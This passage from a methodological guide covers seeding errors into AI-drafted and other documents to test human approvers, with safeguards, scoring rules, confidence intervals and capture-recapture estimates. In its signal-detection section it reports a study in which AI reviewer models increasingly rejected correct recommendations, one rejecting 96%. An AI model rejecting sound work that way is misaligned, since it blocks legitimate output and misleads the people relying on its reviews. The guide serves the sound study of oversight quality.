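A tester can plant an error in a made-up item or in a real one. Evans and colleagues used real mammograms but gave them invented names, dates of birth, record numbers and medical histories. They also blocked the planted cases from official interpretation, and no patient was waiting for a result. Made-up items are safer for testing letters to individuals. An office can invent a claimant and see whether the approver notices that the AI draft applies the wrong income limit. But it has to build a believable file and keep the invented claimant out of payment runs and official statistics.

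When a document exists only once, like the library's budget memo, the tester has to alter the real draft. Suppose the tester changes last year's overspend from $410,000 to $140,000, and the memo is due to the finance committee on Friday. The following procedure keeps the wrong figure from reaching the committee.

1. Before planting the error, the tester enters it in a *sealed register*, a list that approvers and their managers can't open and that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The entry gives the document's number, the page, both figures, the account that proves which is right, and the time by which the error must be out, say noon on Thursday.
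2. A *custodian* keeps the register and has the authority to stop any document listed in it. The custodian works outside the review chain, so the results do not reflect on them or on their manager. A deputy covers absences.
3. Approved documents go into a holding queue instead of straight to the committee's clerk. Software compares each document's number with the register and holds any match. Every document waits equally long, seeded or not, so that the delay does not reveal the test. If the software can't read the register, nothing leaves the queue.
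4. The custodian tells the approver about the test and returns a *corrected copy* with the right figure, keeping any other changes the approver made. The approver then reads and approves that copy.
5. The custodian aborts the test if the deadline moves forward, the holding queue fails, someone outside the test starts to rely on the wrong figure, or noon on Thursday passes. In a doubtful case, the custodian removes the error first and discusses it afterwards.
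6. At the end of each week, the custodian checks that every error in the register has come out of the live documents. Aborted tests go into a separate count, because they are neither catches nor misses.

Each step can fail, as the airport programmes show. *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), a US government audit from the early days of threat image projection, found no controls over the use of the program's restricted passwords. Someone with access to the tests could in principle warn colleagues or change the settings. GAO also found gaps in record-keeping, with nearly 14% of airports reporting no threat image data in 2013. At some airports the TSA had switched the system off because it did not work with new X-ray machines, and others had older machines from which staff had to upload the results by hand. A weekly check of the register would expose such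 gaps.

The holding queue also can't catch copies that leave by another route. An approver may forward the draft to a colleague before signing it, or quote the overspend in a meeting. Short time limits reduce this risk, and the custodian should be able to see who has opened or forwarded the draft. Live tests are unsuitable for drafts that people act on before or at the moment of approval, such as instructions for a patient's medication or payments that clear immediately.

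A planted error can also cause trouble when it is caught. An approver who spots the wrong overspend figure may telephone the accounts office, which then spends an afternoon looking for a mistake in its own books. The custodian should reveal the test as soon as the approver reports the error. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to enter a final abnormal report, the point at which follow-up of an imaginary patient might have begun. The researchers did not have to reveal the misses, because the cases were already blocked and nobody needed a corrected report. When the test alters a real memo, the custodian has to reveal misses too, because the approver must approve the right version whether or not they caught the error.

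### Signatures on false records

Signing some documents is the official act, as when a doctor certifies a death, an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, or an official swears a statement for a court. A custodian may have no time to step in between approval and effect. If the signer misses a seeded error, they have signed a false record, and the tester has caused it. Depending on the country and the document, either of them may face legal trouble, even though neither meant to deceive anyone.

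Withdrawing the document may not solve the problem. Public bodies often have to keep official records, so deleting the false version could break another rule. If it stays in the file without a label, someone may find it years later and take it for genuine. It could also be used in a lawsuit as evidence that the official signs false statements.

The simplest solution is to test an earlier step. In many offices, the responsible person first marks a document as ready for signature, and the tester can measure whether they catch the error then. The custodian replaces the document before the signing page opens. This does not test what the person does when signing, and someone who approves carelessly at the earlier stage might still read the final version. Where no earlier step exists, an open test on a clearly marked copy is safer, though it measures whether the person can catch the error, not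 whether they would in ordinary work.

A lawyer should approve the plan before anyone alters an official document. The custodian should keep the altered version with the register, with every page labelled as a test. The custodian should never transfer a signature or electronic approval from it to the corrected copy, which needs a new one because the official approved the text with the wrong figure.

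## Scoring catches and calculating the detection rate

When a test ends, the tester has a register of seeded errors and the reviewers' comments, edits and approvals. To calculate the detection rate from these, the tester applies the rule for what counts as a catch, which was fixed before the test.

### What counts as a catch

Suppose a tester plants one wrong figure in each of 20 drafts. An approver who notices the figure might flag it ("please check this"), explain what is wrong ("the accounts show $410,000"), correct it, or reject the draft. The table shows one invented set of 20 responses, scored using each of these actions as the criterion for a catch.

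| What the approver did | Drafts | Flagged | Explained | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the error, put in the right figure and approved | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explained the error and rejected the draft | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explained the error, put in another wrong figure and approved | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrote "please check" beside the figure and approved | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
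| Rejected the draft for an unrelated reason | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Approved without comment | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 5 (25%) | 6 (30%) |

The best rule depends on what the organisation wants to know. Flags are the most useful evidence of whether people read the drafts, because an approver who writes "please check" beside the wrong figure has at least looked at it. Explanations are better evidence of ability, because a vague comment doesn't count. To find out how many wrong figures would have left the office, the organisation should count the drafts that the approver either corrected or rejected. There are 11 of those, but in two the approver never mentioned the figure and might well pass it when the draft comes back. The tester can use one rule for the main detection rate and report the other rates beside it.

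A rejection is better evidence that the reviewer found the error if the reviewer gives the right reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. When the models rejected a faulty recommendation, they named the broken requirement 98% of the time. Without checking the reasons, the researchers could not have told whether the models were finding the errors or just rejecting a lot of recommendations, which some of them also did.

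The tester also needs a marking key with example answers for each error. For the overspend, the key might accept "doesn't match the accounts" but not "seems low". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well people work with an AI assistant, and two of its marking rules are useful here. First, each fault counts only once, so a wrong figure that appears in both the summary and a table is one error. Second, when a marker is unsure, the owner of the test makes a ruling and adds it to the key so that later markers treat similar answers alike.

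### Scoring by two raters

Even with a key, someone has to decide whether a comment such as "the overspend looks odd" identifies the error. In the BMJ's training trial, two researchers independently counted the major errors each review identified, and Schroter and colleagues used the average of the two counts. Neither researcher knew who had written the review or whether that referee had been trained. A rater who knew might have read a vague comment more generously when it came from a trained referee. An organisation can do the same by removing names, dates and team labels from the responses, shuffling them, and having two people score them separately.

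The two researchers' counts had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. When pairs of editors rated the overall quality of the same reviews, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.65. Counting planted errors is therefore more repeatable than rating overall quality, though it leaves out much of what makes a review useful.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement for yes-or-no scores that allows for chance. If two raters agree on 90 of 100 responses and each counts 60 as catches, chance would make them agree on about 52. They agreed on 38 of the other 48, so kappa is 38 ÷ 48, or 0.79. A third person, also without seeing names, can settle the disagreements. If most disagreements concern the same error, the key for that error is probably unclear.

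An organisation with hundreds of comments to score may want an AI model to do the first round. Chen and colleagues used two AI judges to sort 934 reasons for rejecting correct recommendations into four categories, and had two people sort 103 of them. Agreement (kappa) was 0.87 between the two people but 0.71 to 0.76 between the people and the AI judges, so people should still check a sample. Peh and colleagues advise using a model from a different family from the one that drafted the work, because language models tend to rate their own text more highly.

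### Reviewers who stop early

Counting reported errors measures detection only if reviewers report everything they notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the unwitting referees in the BMJ's experiment with eight planted errors. She told the editors that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of the flaws and offered a fuller list, but the editors never asked for it. She suspected that many other referees had done the same. Even if all three flaws were planted errors, she would have scored only 3 out of 8, although her review gave the editors enough to reject the paper. She also objected that the BMJ treated reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors, when she saw it as a matter of interpretation and judgement.

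The later training trial gives her objection some support. Untrained referees reported an average of only 2.1 of the nine major errors in the second paper, yet 76% recommended rejecting it. Schroter and colleagues conceded that some referees may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper.

But stopping early cannot explain all the misses. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the same trial further in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* and found that referees who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of the referees who did not recommend rejection mentioned biased randomisation, a flaw in how the study assigned people to groups, compared with more than 60% of those who did. Referees willing to see a paper published have no obvious reason to keep quiet about a serious flaw, so most of them probably missed it.

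The simplest remedy is to plant one serious error in each draft, so that a reviewer who reports it and stops has missed nothing, though this takes more drafts. Another option is to score the final decision, which would have given Greenhalgh full marks. However, the tester learns less from a decision about what the reviewer noticed, and needs clean controls to interpret it. In an open test, the tester can ask for a complete list and follow up with any reviewer who offers more. If an approver in a blind test sends a draft back because of an error on page 2, the tester should count any errors on later pages as untested, not missed.

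### How precise the rate is

A detection rate from 20 errors is a rough estimate, so the tester should report it with a 95% confidence interval. If the tester repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The usual textbook interval works badly in small studies. For 20 catches out of 20 it runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty left. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on testing language models, simulated thousands of small tests. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which for *k* catches out of *n* errors has these limits:

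(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

For 12 catches out of 20, the interval is (13.92 ± 4.70) ÷ 23.84, or about 39% to 78%. The reviewer's true detection rate for such errors could therefore be below half or above three-quarters. For 120 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. For a perfect 20 out of 20, it is 84% to 100%.

The interval allows only for chance, not for seeded errors that were easier than real ones or for reviewers who recognised the test.

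### Errors that share a document

The Wilson formula also assumes that each catch or miss is independent of the others, which is rarely true of errors in the same document. An approver who never opens a draft misses all five errors in it, while one who reads it closely may catch all five. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of errors in each document, and ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how strongly the results within a document are related. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if reviewers always catch either all the errors in a document or none.

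With five errors in each document and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. A hundred errors in 20 documents therefore provide about as much information as 45 independent errors (100 ÷ 2.2). If reviewers catch 60 of the 100, the interval is 46% to 73%, compared with 50% to 69% from the uncorrected formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that shrinking the sample size is not enough, and that the multiplier of 1.96 must also rise when there are few groups. For 20 documents, a common choice is 2.09, which widens the interval slightly, to between 45% and 74%.

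The tester has to estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier studies. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. The BMJ's referees seem to fit this range. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the catches had been independent and all the errors equally easy to catch, the standard deviation would have been about 1.36. The variance was therefore about twice as large as independence would produce, which implies a design effect of about 2 and a ρ of about 0.12.

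Approval work could have a much higher ρ, because some approvers may not read the draft at all. If approvers leave 30% of drafts unread and catch 85% of the errors in the rest, ρ is about 0.63. At five errors per document, 100 errors would then provide only as much information as about 28 independent ones. The design effect also rises when the number of errors varies between documents. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a formula for groups of unequal size, under which the design effect of 2.2 would rise to about 2.6 if documents held five errors on average with a standard deviation of 2.5.

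Results are also correlated when they share a reviewer or an error. If three approvers handle 30 test drafts each, the 90 results mostly show how those three people perform. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments on only 19 tasks, so they based their error margins on the tasks. Asking the same models about the same restaurants again would have told them little about how the models handle other tasks.

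### How many errors a comparison needs

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether one team catches 50% of seeded errors and another 70%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

errors per team = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

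The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. For detection rates of 50% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or 91 errors per team after rounding up. With 20 errors per team, the study would detect the difference about one time in four. Smaller differences require more errors, with 167 per team needed to tell 50% from 65% and 385 to tell 50% from 60%.

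These figures assume one error per document. With five per document and a ρ of 0.3, each team needs about 2.2 times as many errors, or 200 in 40 documents. Planting several errors in each document therefore requires fewer documents but more errors.

Checking one team against a fixed standard needs fewer seeded errors than comparing two teams. If the standard is 70% and the team's true detection rate is 50%, about 44 errors are enough. An approver who receives one seeded error a week would reach that number in less than a year, but comparing two such approvers would take nearly two years. Most organisations will therefore have to compare teams rather than individuals.

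### Sensitivity and bias

A test that scores only catches "rewards suspicion", as Peh and colleagues put it. An approver who rejected every draft without reading it would score 100%.

*Signal detection theory*, which comes from the psychology of perception, combines the catch rate with the false-alarm rate. It assumes that every draft arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, that flawed drafts arouse more on average, and that the reviewer rejects a draft when the suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how much more suspicion flawed drafts arouse than sound ones, on average. *Bias*, written c, measures where the reviewer sets the threshold.

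d′ = Z(catch rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(catch rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejecting, and a positive c towards approving. Because Z is infinite at 0% and 100%, testers usually add one half to each count and one to each total.

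Suppose four reviewers each judge 20 drafts with a seeded error and 20 clean controls:

| Reviewer | Flawed drafts rejected | Clean controls rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Suspicious | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1.71 | −0.61 |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 | −1.98 |
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 1.98 |

The careful reviewer's d′ is Z(16.5/21) − Z(2.5/21), or 0.79 + 1.18 = 1.97. The reviewer who rejects everything and the one who approves everything both have a d′ of zero, because neither treats flawed drafts differently from sound ones. The suspicious reviewer catches three more errors than the careful one but sends back six more sound drafts.

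With so few drafts, d′ is imprecise. The 95% interval for the careful reviewer runs from about 1.0 to 2.9, so the gap between 1.97 and 1.71 could easily be due to chance. A report for managers could instead show the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is easier to explain. That difference is 70 points for the careful reviewer, 55 for the suspicious one and zero for the other two.

When reviewers comment on individual passages instead of giving a verdict on the whole draft, calculating a false-alarm rate requires a fixed number of correct passages as the denominator. Each of the two versions of the library memo contains four of the eight test passages in their correct form, which provides that number.

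The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how misleading a catch rate alone can be. They attached increasingly detailed accounts of how an AI assistant had supposedly checked its recommendation. As the accounts grew longer, the reviewing models' catch rate stayed between 99% and 100%, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. One model rejected 96% of correct recommendations. Sensitivity hardly changed while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the models had become more likely to reject recommendations but hardly better at telling good ones from bad. The reviewers were AI models and the evidence of each error was always on the screen, so people might respond differently. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the same method to people who work with AI, and argues that a system's recommendation can change how much evidence they require before they decide.

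Some bias is sensible. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form multiplies the odds that a draft is sound by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If 2% of drafts contain an error, the odds are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, an approver should reject a draft only when the evidence they have seen is at least 49 times as likely in a flawed draft as in a sound one. If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to 1. An approver who becomes more lenient when errors are rare may therefore be acting reasonably, unless the errors are serious. This reasoning doesn't justify approving drafts unread, because the approver then has no evidence to weigh.

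### Weighting by severity

A plain count gives a misnumbered list of branches the same weight as a missing grant condition. The library memo has five major errors and three minor ones. A reviewer who catches only the five major errors scores 5 out of 8, and so does one who catches two major errors and all three minor ones. If a major error is worth five points and a minor one is worth one, the first reviewer scores 89% and the second scores 46%. If a major error is worth two points instead, the scores are 77% and 54%.

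The ranking is the same under both weightings, but the gap between the two reviewers nearly doubles when the weight goes from two to five. Few organisations could justify counting a major error as five minor ones rather than two. If the cost of each error is known, the tester can use that as the weight. Otherwise, it is usually better to report separate rates for major and minor errors. In the BMJ trial, including the minor errors in the total did not change the results.

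Any weighted total also lets a reviewer make up for a serious miss with enough small catches. Peh and colleagues prevent this by capping the result after a serious failure, however good the rest of the work is. For an approver, the rule might be that a draft fails if the approver misses any error that would cause a wrongful payment or reveal private information. A cap is better for deciding whether a draft was safe to send than for judging the approver, since even a careful reader will occasionally miss a serious error.

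## Estimating the errors nobody planted

A tester who knows what share of the seeded errors a reviewer caught can estimate how many original errors that reviewer missed. Two reviewers can make a similar estimate without seeded errors by comparing what each found. Neither estimate is precise, and the second tends to be too low.

### Estimating from seeded errors

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors in a long report and also finds 30 original ones. If both kinds are equally easy to catch, those 30 are 60% of the total:

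original errors = original errors found ÷ detection rate = 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

About 20 original errors therefore remain. This is Mills's method.

The result is very uncertain. With a 95% interval of 39% to 78% for the detection rate, the report could have contained from 38 to 78 original errors, of which 8 to 48 remain. Chance also affects how many original errors the reviewer finds, which widens the range further. If the reviewer had caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 45 and 57 original errors, but planting that many would change how people read the report.

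The estimate works even if some errors are harder to find than others, as long as the seeded errors have the same mix of easy and hard ones as the original errors. The software engineer John Musa and his colleagues doubted that testers could achieve this, because they thought seeded program errors were much easier to find than natural ones. If they were right, the detection rate for seeded errors is higher than the rate for original errors, and the estimate of how many errors remain is too low.

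*Estimating the Number of Errors In a System Using a Martingale Approach* (Yip, 1995) shows how to correct for the difference when the tester knows its size. The model gives each kind of error its own rate of discovery. If original errors turn up at half the rate of seeded ones, a tester who has found 60% of the seeded errors has found only about 37% of the original ones, and the estimate for the report rises from 50 to 82. Yip simulated a system with 400 original errors and 50 seeded ones, again with the original errors turning up at half the rate. The average estimate was close to 400. The standard deviation of the estimates was about 100 when the search stopped after finding 30% of the seeded errors, and 40 to 50 when it continued to 90%.

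The ratio is hard to know because it depends on errors that nobody has found. An organisation could estimate it roughly from old documents by comparing the share of seeded errors its reviewers caught with the share of original errors they caught, including in the total any original errors discovered later.

### Estimating from the overlap between two reviewers

*Capture-recapture* replaces the seeded errors with a second reviewer. Suppose two people read the same report without consulting each other. The first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. The first reviewer's 24 errors can now do the job of seeded errors. The second reviewer caught 12 of them, or half, so the 20 errors that the second reviewer found should be about half of all the errors in the report:

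total errors = 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

Together the two found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so about 8 remain. This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*, named after two biologists who counted ducks and fish in a similar way. S. L. Basin applied the idea to software in 1973, using the errors one tester found in place of Mills's seeded errors.

The mathematician George Pólya gave a short argument for this estimate in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Suppose a text has *N* misprints, and two proofreaders notice each one with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first should find about *Np* misprints and the second about *Nq*. If they work independently, both should find about *Npq*. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives *Np* × *Nq* ÷ *Npq* = *N*. The probabilities cancel, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how good either proofreader is. To estimate how many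 misprints both missed, multiply the number only the first found by the number only the second found, then divide by the number both found. If those numbers are 12, 8 and 12, the estimate is 12 × 8 ÷ 12 = 8. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) uses the same derivation for software reviewers.

The formula is unstable when the reviewers have few errors in common. If they find 6 and 5 errors with 2 in common, the estimate is 15. With 1 in common it is 30, and with none it does not exist, because the formula divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction of 1951 reduces this problem by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

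total errors = (24 + 1) × (20 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 = 39.4

Chapman's version gives 13, 20 and 41 for the smaller example. It changes the estimate little when the overlap is large, and it always produces a number, though an estimate based on no overlap is little more than a guess. Even the estimate of 39.4 has a standard error of about 4.6, so the true total could reasonably be anything from 32, the number already found, to about 48.

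Capture-recapture assumes that both reviewers read the same version, that they work independently, and that all errors are equally easy to catch. The tester also has to recognise when two comments refer to the same error. One mistaken assumption may produce a wrong figure on page 3 and a wrong conclusion on page 9. If one reviewer flags the figure, the other flags the conclusion, and the tester counts two errors, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 4 of the first reviewer's 24 comments were false alarms that the second reviewer did not share, the estimate should have been 20 × 20 ÷ 12, or 33, instead of 40.

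The formula depends on reviewers finding errors independently. Reviewers who talk to each other find more of the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of error have fewer finds in common, which makes it too high. For example, an accountant finds 18 errors in a contract, mostly in the figures, and a lawyer finds 15, mostly in the legal terms, with 3 in common. The formula gives 90 errors (18 × 15 ÷ 3), even if the contract contains only the 30 they found.

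Joseph Strayhorn's *Estimating the Errors Remaining in a Data Set* (1990) describes both approaches for people who check research data. In the *known-errors method*, someone adds errors to the data before a checker looks for mistakes. In the *duplicate-performance method*, two people check the data separately and compare their results. The known-errors method suits work that only one person checks, while duplicate performance suits an office that can spare a second person but can't risk false entries in its data.

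Hospital pharmacies often work in the second way, with a pharmacist checking medicines that somebody else has prepared. In 1999, Facchinetti and colleagues seeded dispensing errors in a hospital pharmacy to measure how many the checks detected. Suppose pharmacists in such a test catch 45 of 50 seeded errors and, in the same period, 90 original ones. The detection rate is 90%, so staff probably made about 100 original errors, about 10 of which got past the check. Seeding should work relatively well here because many dispensing errors are of a few simple kinds, such as the wrong drug, strength or quantity, and a tester can reproduce them exactly.

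### Why unequal difficulty makes the estimate too low

Capture-recapture can fail badly even when two reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose a report contains 40 errors, of which 20 are easy and 20 are hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy error and a 10% chance of catching a hard one. On average, the results are:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
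| In the report | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Caught by each reviewer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Caught by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Caught by at least one | 19.8 | 3.8 | 23.6 |

About 16 errors remain, nearly all of them hard. But the formula gives a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4, or about 24 errors, which is barely more than the reviewers have already found. The reviewers agree because both catch the easy errors, and under the formula, that much agreement implies that they have found almost everything.

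When both reviewers find the same errors hard, the size of the mistake depends on how much the catch rates vary between errors:

estimate ≈ true total ÷ (1 + CV²)

CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation of the catch rates divided by their average. Here it is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and 40 ÷ 1.64 is again about 24.

Seeding does not have this weakness if the seeded errors are a fair sample of the original ones. If a tester planted ten easy errors and ten hard ones in the same report, a single reviewer would catch about half of them. The reviewer would also find about 20 original errors, and 20 ÷ 0.5 gives the right total of 40. But if the tester planted only easy errors, the reviewer would catch about 90% of them, and the estimate would be 20 ÷ 0.9, or about 22, which is less accurate than the capture-recapture estimate.

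One remedy is to estimate easy and hard errors separately, which gives 20 of each with the average figures in the table. In a single report, however, two reviewers would have no hard error in common about four times out of five, so the formula usually couldn't be used to estimate the number of hard errors. The tester also has to decide which errors are hard after seeing only the ones that somebody found.

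Seeded errors can reveal the problem, since the tester knows how many there are. Suppose two reviewers catch 12 and 11 of 20 seeded errors, with 9 in common. Capture-recapture applied to the seeded errors alone gives 12 × 11 ÷ 9, or about 15, a quarter too low. The estimate for the original errors is probably too low as well. With only 20 seeded errors, a gap this large could just about arise by chance, so the tester should combine the results from several documents before treating the gap as real.

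### Models for more than two reviewers

With several reviewers, statisticians can relax some of the assumptions. Software researchers took four models from wildlife biology. In the models' names, *t* stands for time, because the chance of trapping an animal varies from day to day, just as the chance of catching an error varies from reviewer to reviewer. The letter *h* stands for heterogeneity, because some animals are harder to trap than others.

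| Model | Do reviewers differ in skill? | Do errors differ in difficulty? | Usual estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No | Maximum likelihood |
| Mt | Yes | No | Maximum likelihood; Chao |
| Mh | No | Yes | Jackknife; Chao |
| Mth | Yes | Yes | Chao |

*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the total that makes the observed catches most probable. For two reviewers, the maximum likelihood estimate for Mt is the Lincoln-Petersen formula, and the statistician Anne Chao's estimate is the same as Chapman's. Model Mth calculates the chance of a catch by multiplying a number for the reviewer's skill by a number for how easy the error is. This assumes that a better reviewer is better at catching every kind of error, so the model does not fit a team in which one person checks figures and another checks the law.

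The estimators for Mh look at how many reviewers caught each error. If many errors have only one finder, there are probably others that nobody found. Suppose five reviewers find 30 different errors between them, of which 10 have exactly one finder and 5 have exactly two. The simplest version of the *jackknife* multiplies the number of errors with one finder by (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of reviewers, and adds the result to the number already found:

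jackknife estimate = 30 + 10 × 4/5 = 38

Chao's estimator for Mh also uses the number of errors with exactly two finders:

Chao's estimate = 30 + 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40

Chao's version responds more strongly to signs that errors are hard to find, but it is less stable. If only one error had been found by exactly two reviewers, the estimate would jump to 80, and if none had, there would be no estimate.

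These models are not much use without several reviewers. In the report with 20 easy and 20 hard errors, the average counts for two reviewers give estimates of 27 by the simple jackknife and 25 by Chao's method, little better than the original formula. With five equally able reviewers, the estimates are about 33 and 41. But on average, fewer than two errors would be found by exactly two of the five reviewers, so Chao's estimate for any one report could be far from 41.

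### How the estimates compare with known totals

Eick, Loader and colleagues at Bell Labs were the first to use capture-recapture in software reviews, in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992). They reported on 13 reviews, most of which found between 20 and 50 errors. The reviewers searched separately before they met, and the researchers used model Mt to estimate how many errors the designs contained. Nobody knew the true numbers, so the researchers asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the reviewers thought they did.

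*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), by Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, is the most thorough test against known totals. They used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in which software professionals had reviewed written requirements for computer systems. Each of the eight document versions had 15 to 29 known errors and six to eight reviewers. The experimenters had put back real errors from earlier drafts or later stages of development. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more reviewers and compared each team's estimate with the true total.

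For teams of two, the typical estimate was 36% too low under M0, 45% too low under Mt and 52% too low with the jackknife. With three reviewers, the typical estimates were still 28% to 34% too low. Chao's estimators were closer on average but sometimes far off, and one estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true total. Briand and colleagues set the limit for typical error at 20% and concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. For teams of four or more, they recommended Mh with the jackknife.

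Allowing for differences in how hard the errors were to find improved the estimates much more than allowing for differences in the reviewers' skill. This may be because the reviewers were all experienced, and a team that included trainees could need a different model. Once a document had about 12 errors, the number of errors mattered less than the number of reviewers. In documents with fewer errors, Chao's estimator for Mh produced no estimate about a fifth of the time, even with four reviewers.

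Briand and colleagues tried correcting estimates for their usual bias, much as an organisation might double estimates that are usually half the true number. The correction did not work for individual documents. Estimates that had been far too low often remained too low, and those that had been nearly right became much too high. Doubling an estimate also doubles its random error.

Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, tested a capture-recapture method on 16 reviews from the same NASA experiments and also found it inaccurate. Its estimates were off by 24% on average, even though each review had at least six reviewers. In one review, six people found 23 of 30 errors and the estimate was 20% too low. Padberg's alternative used the results of past reviews to judge which totals were likely. On half of the reviews its estimates were off by 6.6% on average, but on most of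 the others it was too uncertain to give a usable estimate. It also requires a record of past documents whose true number of errors is at least approximately known.

A much simpler method is to ask the reviewers what share of the errors they think they caught. Briand and colleagues cite a study of software reviewers in which the median error in these estimates was zero. Individual estimates can still be far off, since high and low ones balance out in a median. But this result makes the plausibility check at Bell Labs somewhat more persuasive than it first appears.

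#### Two reviewers

Few offices can put four people on one document, so El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of reviewers in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999). They ran 48 combinations of skill and difficulty 1,000 times each, with 30 errors in every simulated document. Chapman's formula performed best overall and was the only one that always produced an estimate.

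Its accuracy depended on the mix of errors. With two very good reviewers and only easy errors, the typical estimate was exactly right. When a third of the errors were hard, it was 27% too low, and when two-thirds were hard, it was 53% too low. The formula with the coefficient of variation predicts almost the same shortfalls, 26% and 51%.

El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommended Chapman's formula because it can help a manager decide whether a document needs another review, which doesn't always require knowing the exact number of errors. Suppose a company wants its reviewers to find at least 57% of the errors, and they have found 20 out of 30. If the formula estimates that there are only 24 errors, the detection rate appears to be 83% instead of 67%, but the company rightly accepts the document either way. In most of the simulated conditions, decisions based on the formula were better than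 never reviewing anything twice. However, they were often right less than 70% of the time, and when the reviewers had already caught most of the errors, using the formula was sometimes slightly worse than never reviewing anything twice. The simulated reviewers also worked independently, which real colleagues may not.

For short AI drafts, the bigger obstacle is that errors are rare. If 2% of letters contain one, two people would both have to read the same 1,000 letters to have about 20 errors to find. An office could do this once or twice a year with a sample of letters and use the whole batch to estimate roughly how many errors get through, but it would learn almost nothing about any particular letter.

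#### Attempts to correct the shortfall

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995), Wohlin and colleagues tried to account for some errors being harder to find than others by sorting errors into groups and estimating each group separately. They seeded 38 grammar and spelling errors in a text. The ordinary method underestimated the total. Separating the errors that more than 40% of the reviewers had found from the rest brought the estimate closer, but it was still too low. Putting the errors that only one reviewer had found in their own group made it too high. The correction therefore depends on how the tester groups the errors, and the best grouping can vary from one kind of document to another.

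Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, used past results to correct capture-recapture estimates and tested the correction on computer programs with 16 to 35 errors. The corrected estimates were significantly better. The uncorrected method had overestimated the total number of errors, which they attributed to the reviewers having already found nearly all of them. An organisation therefore can't assume that the uncorrected estimate is always too low.

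*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed a decade of published studies. Most of them evaluated the models, and a majority of these recommended Mh with the jackknife. The field lacked experience of using the estimates in real projects. The recommendation may not be final, because *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) analysed data from 73 reviewers, far more than earlier studies had, and found that a newer family of estimators did better than the jackknife.

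### Reviewers who use the same AI

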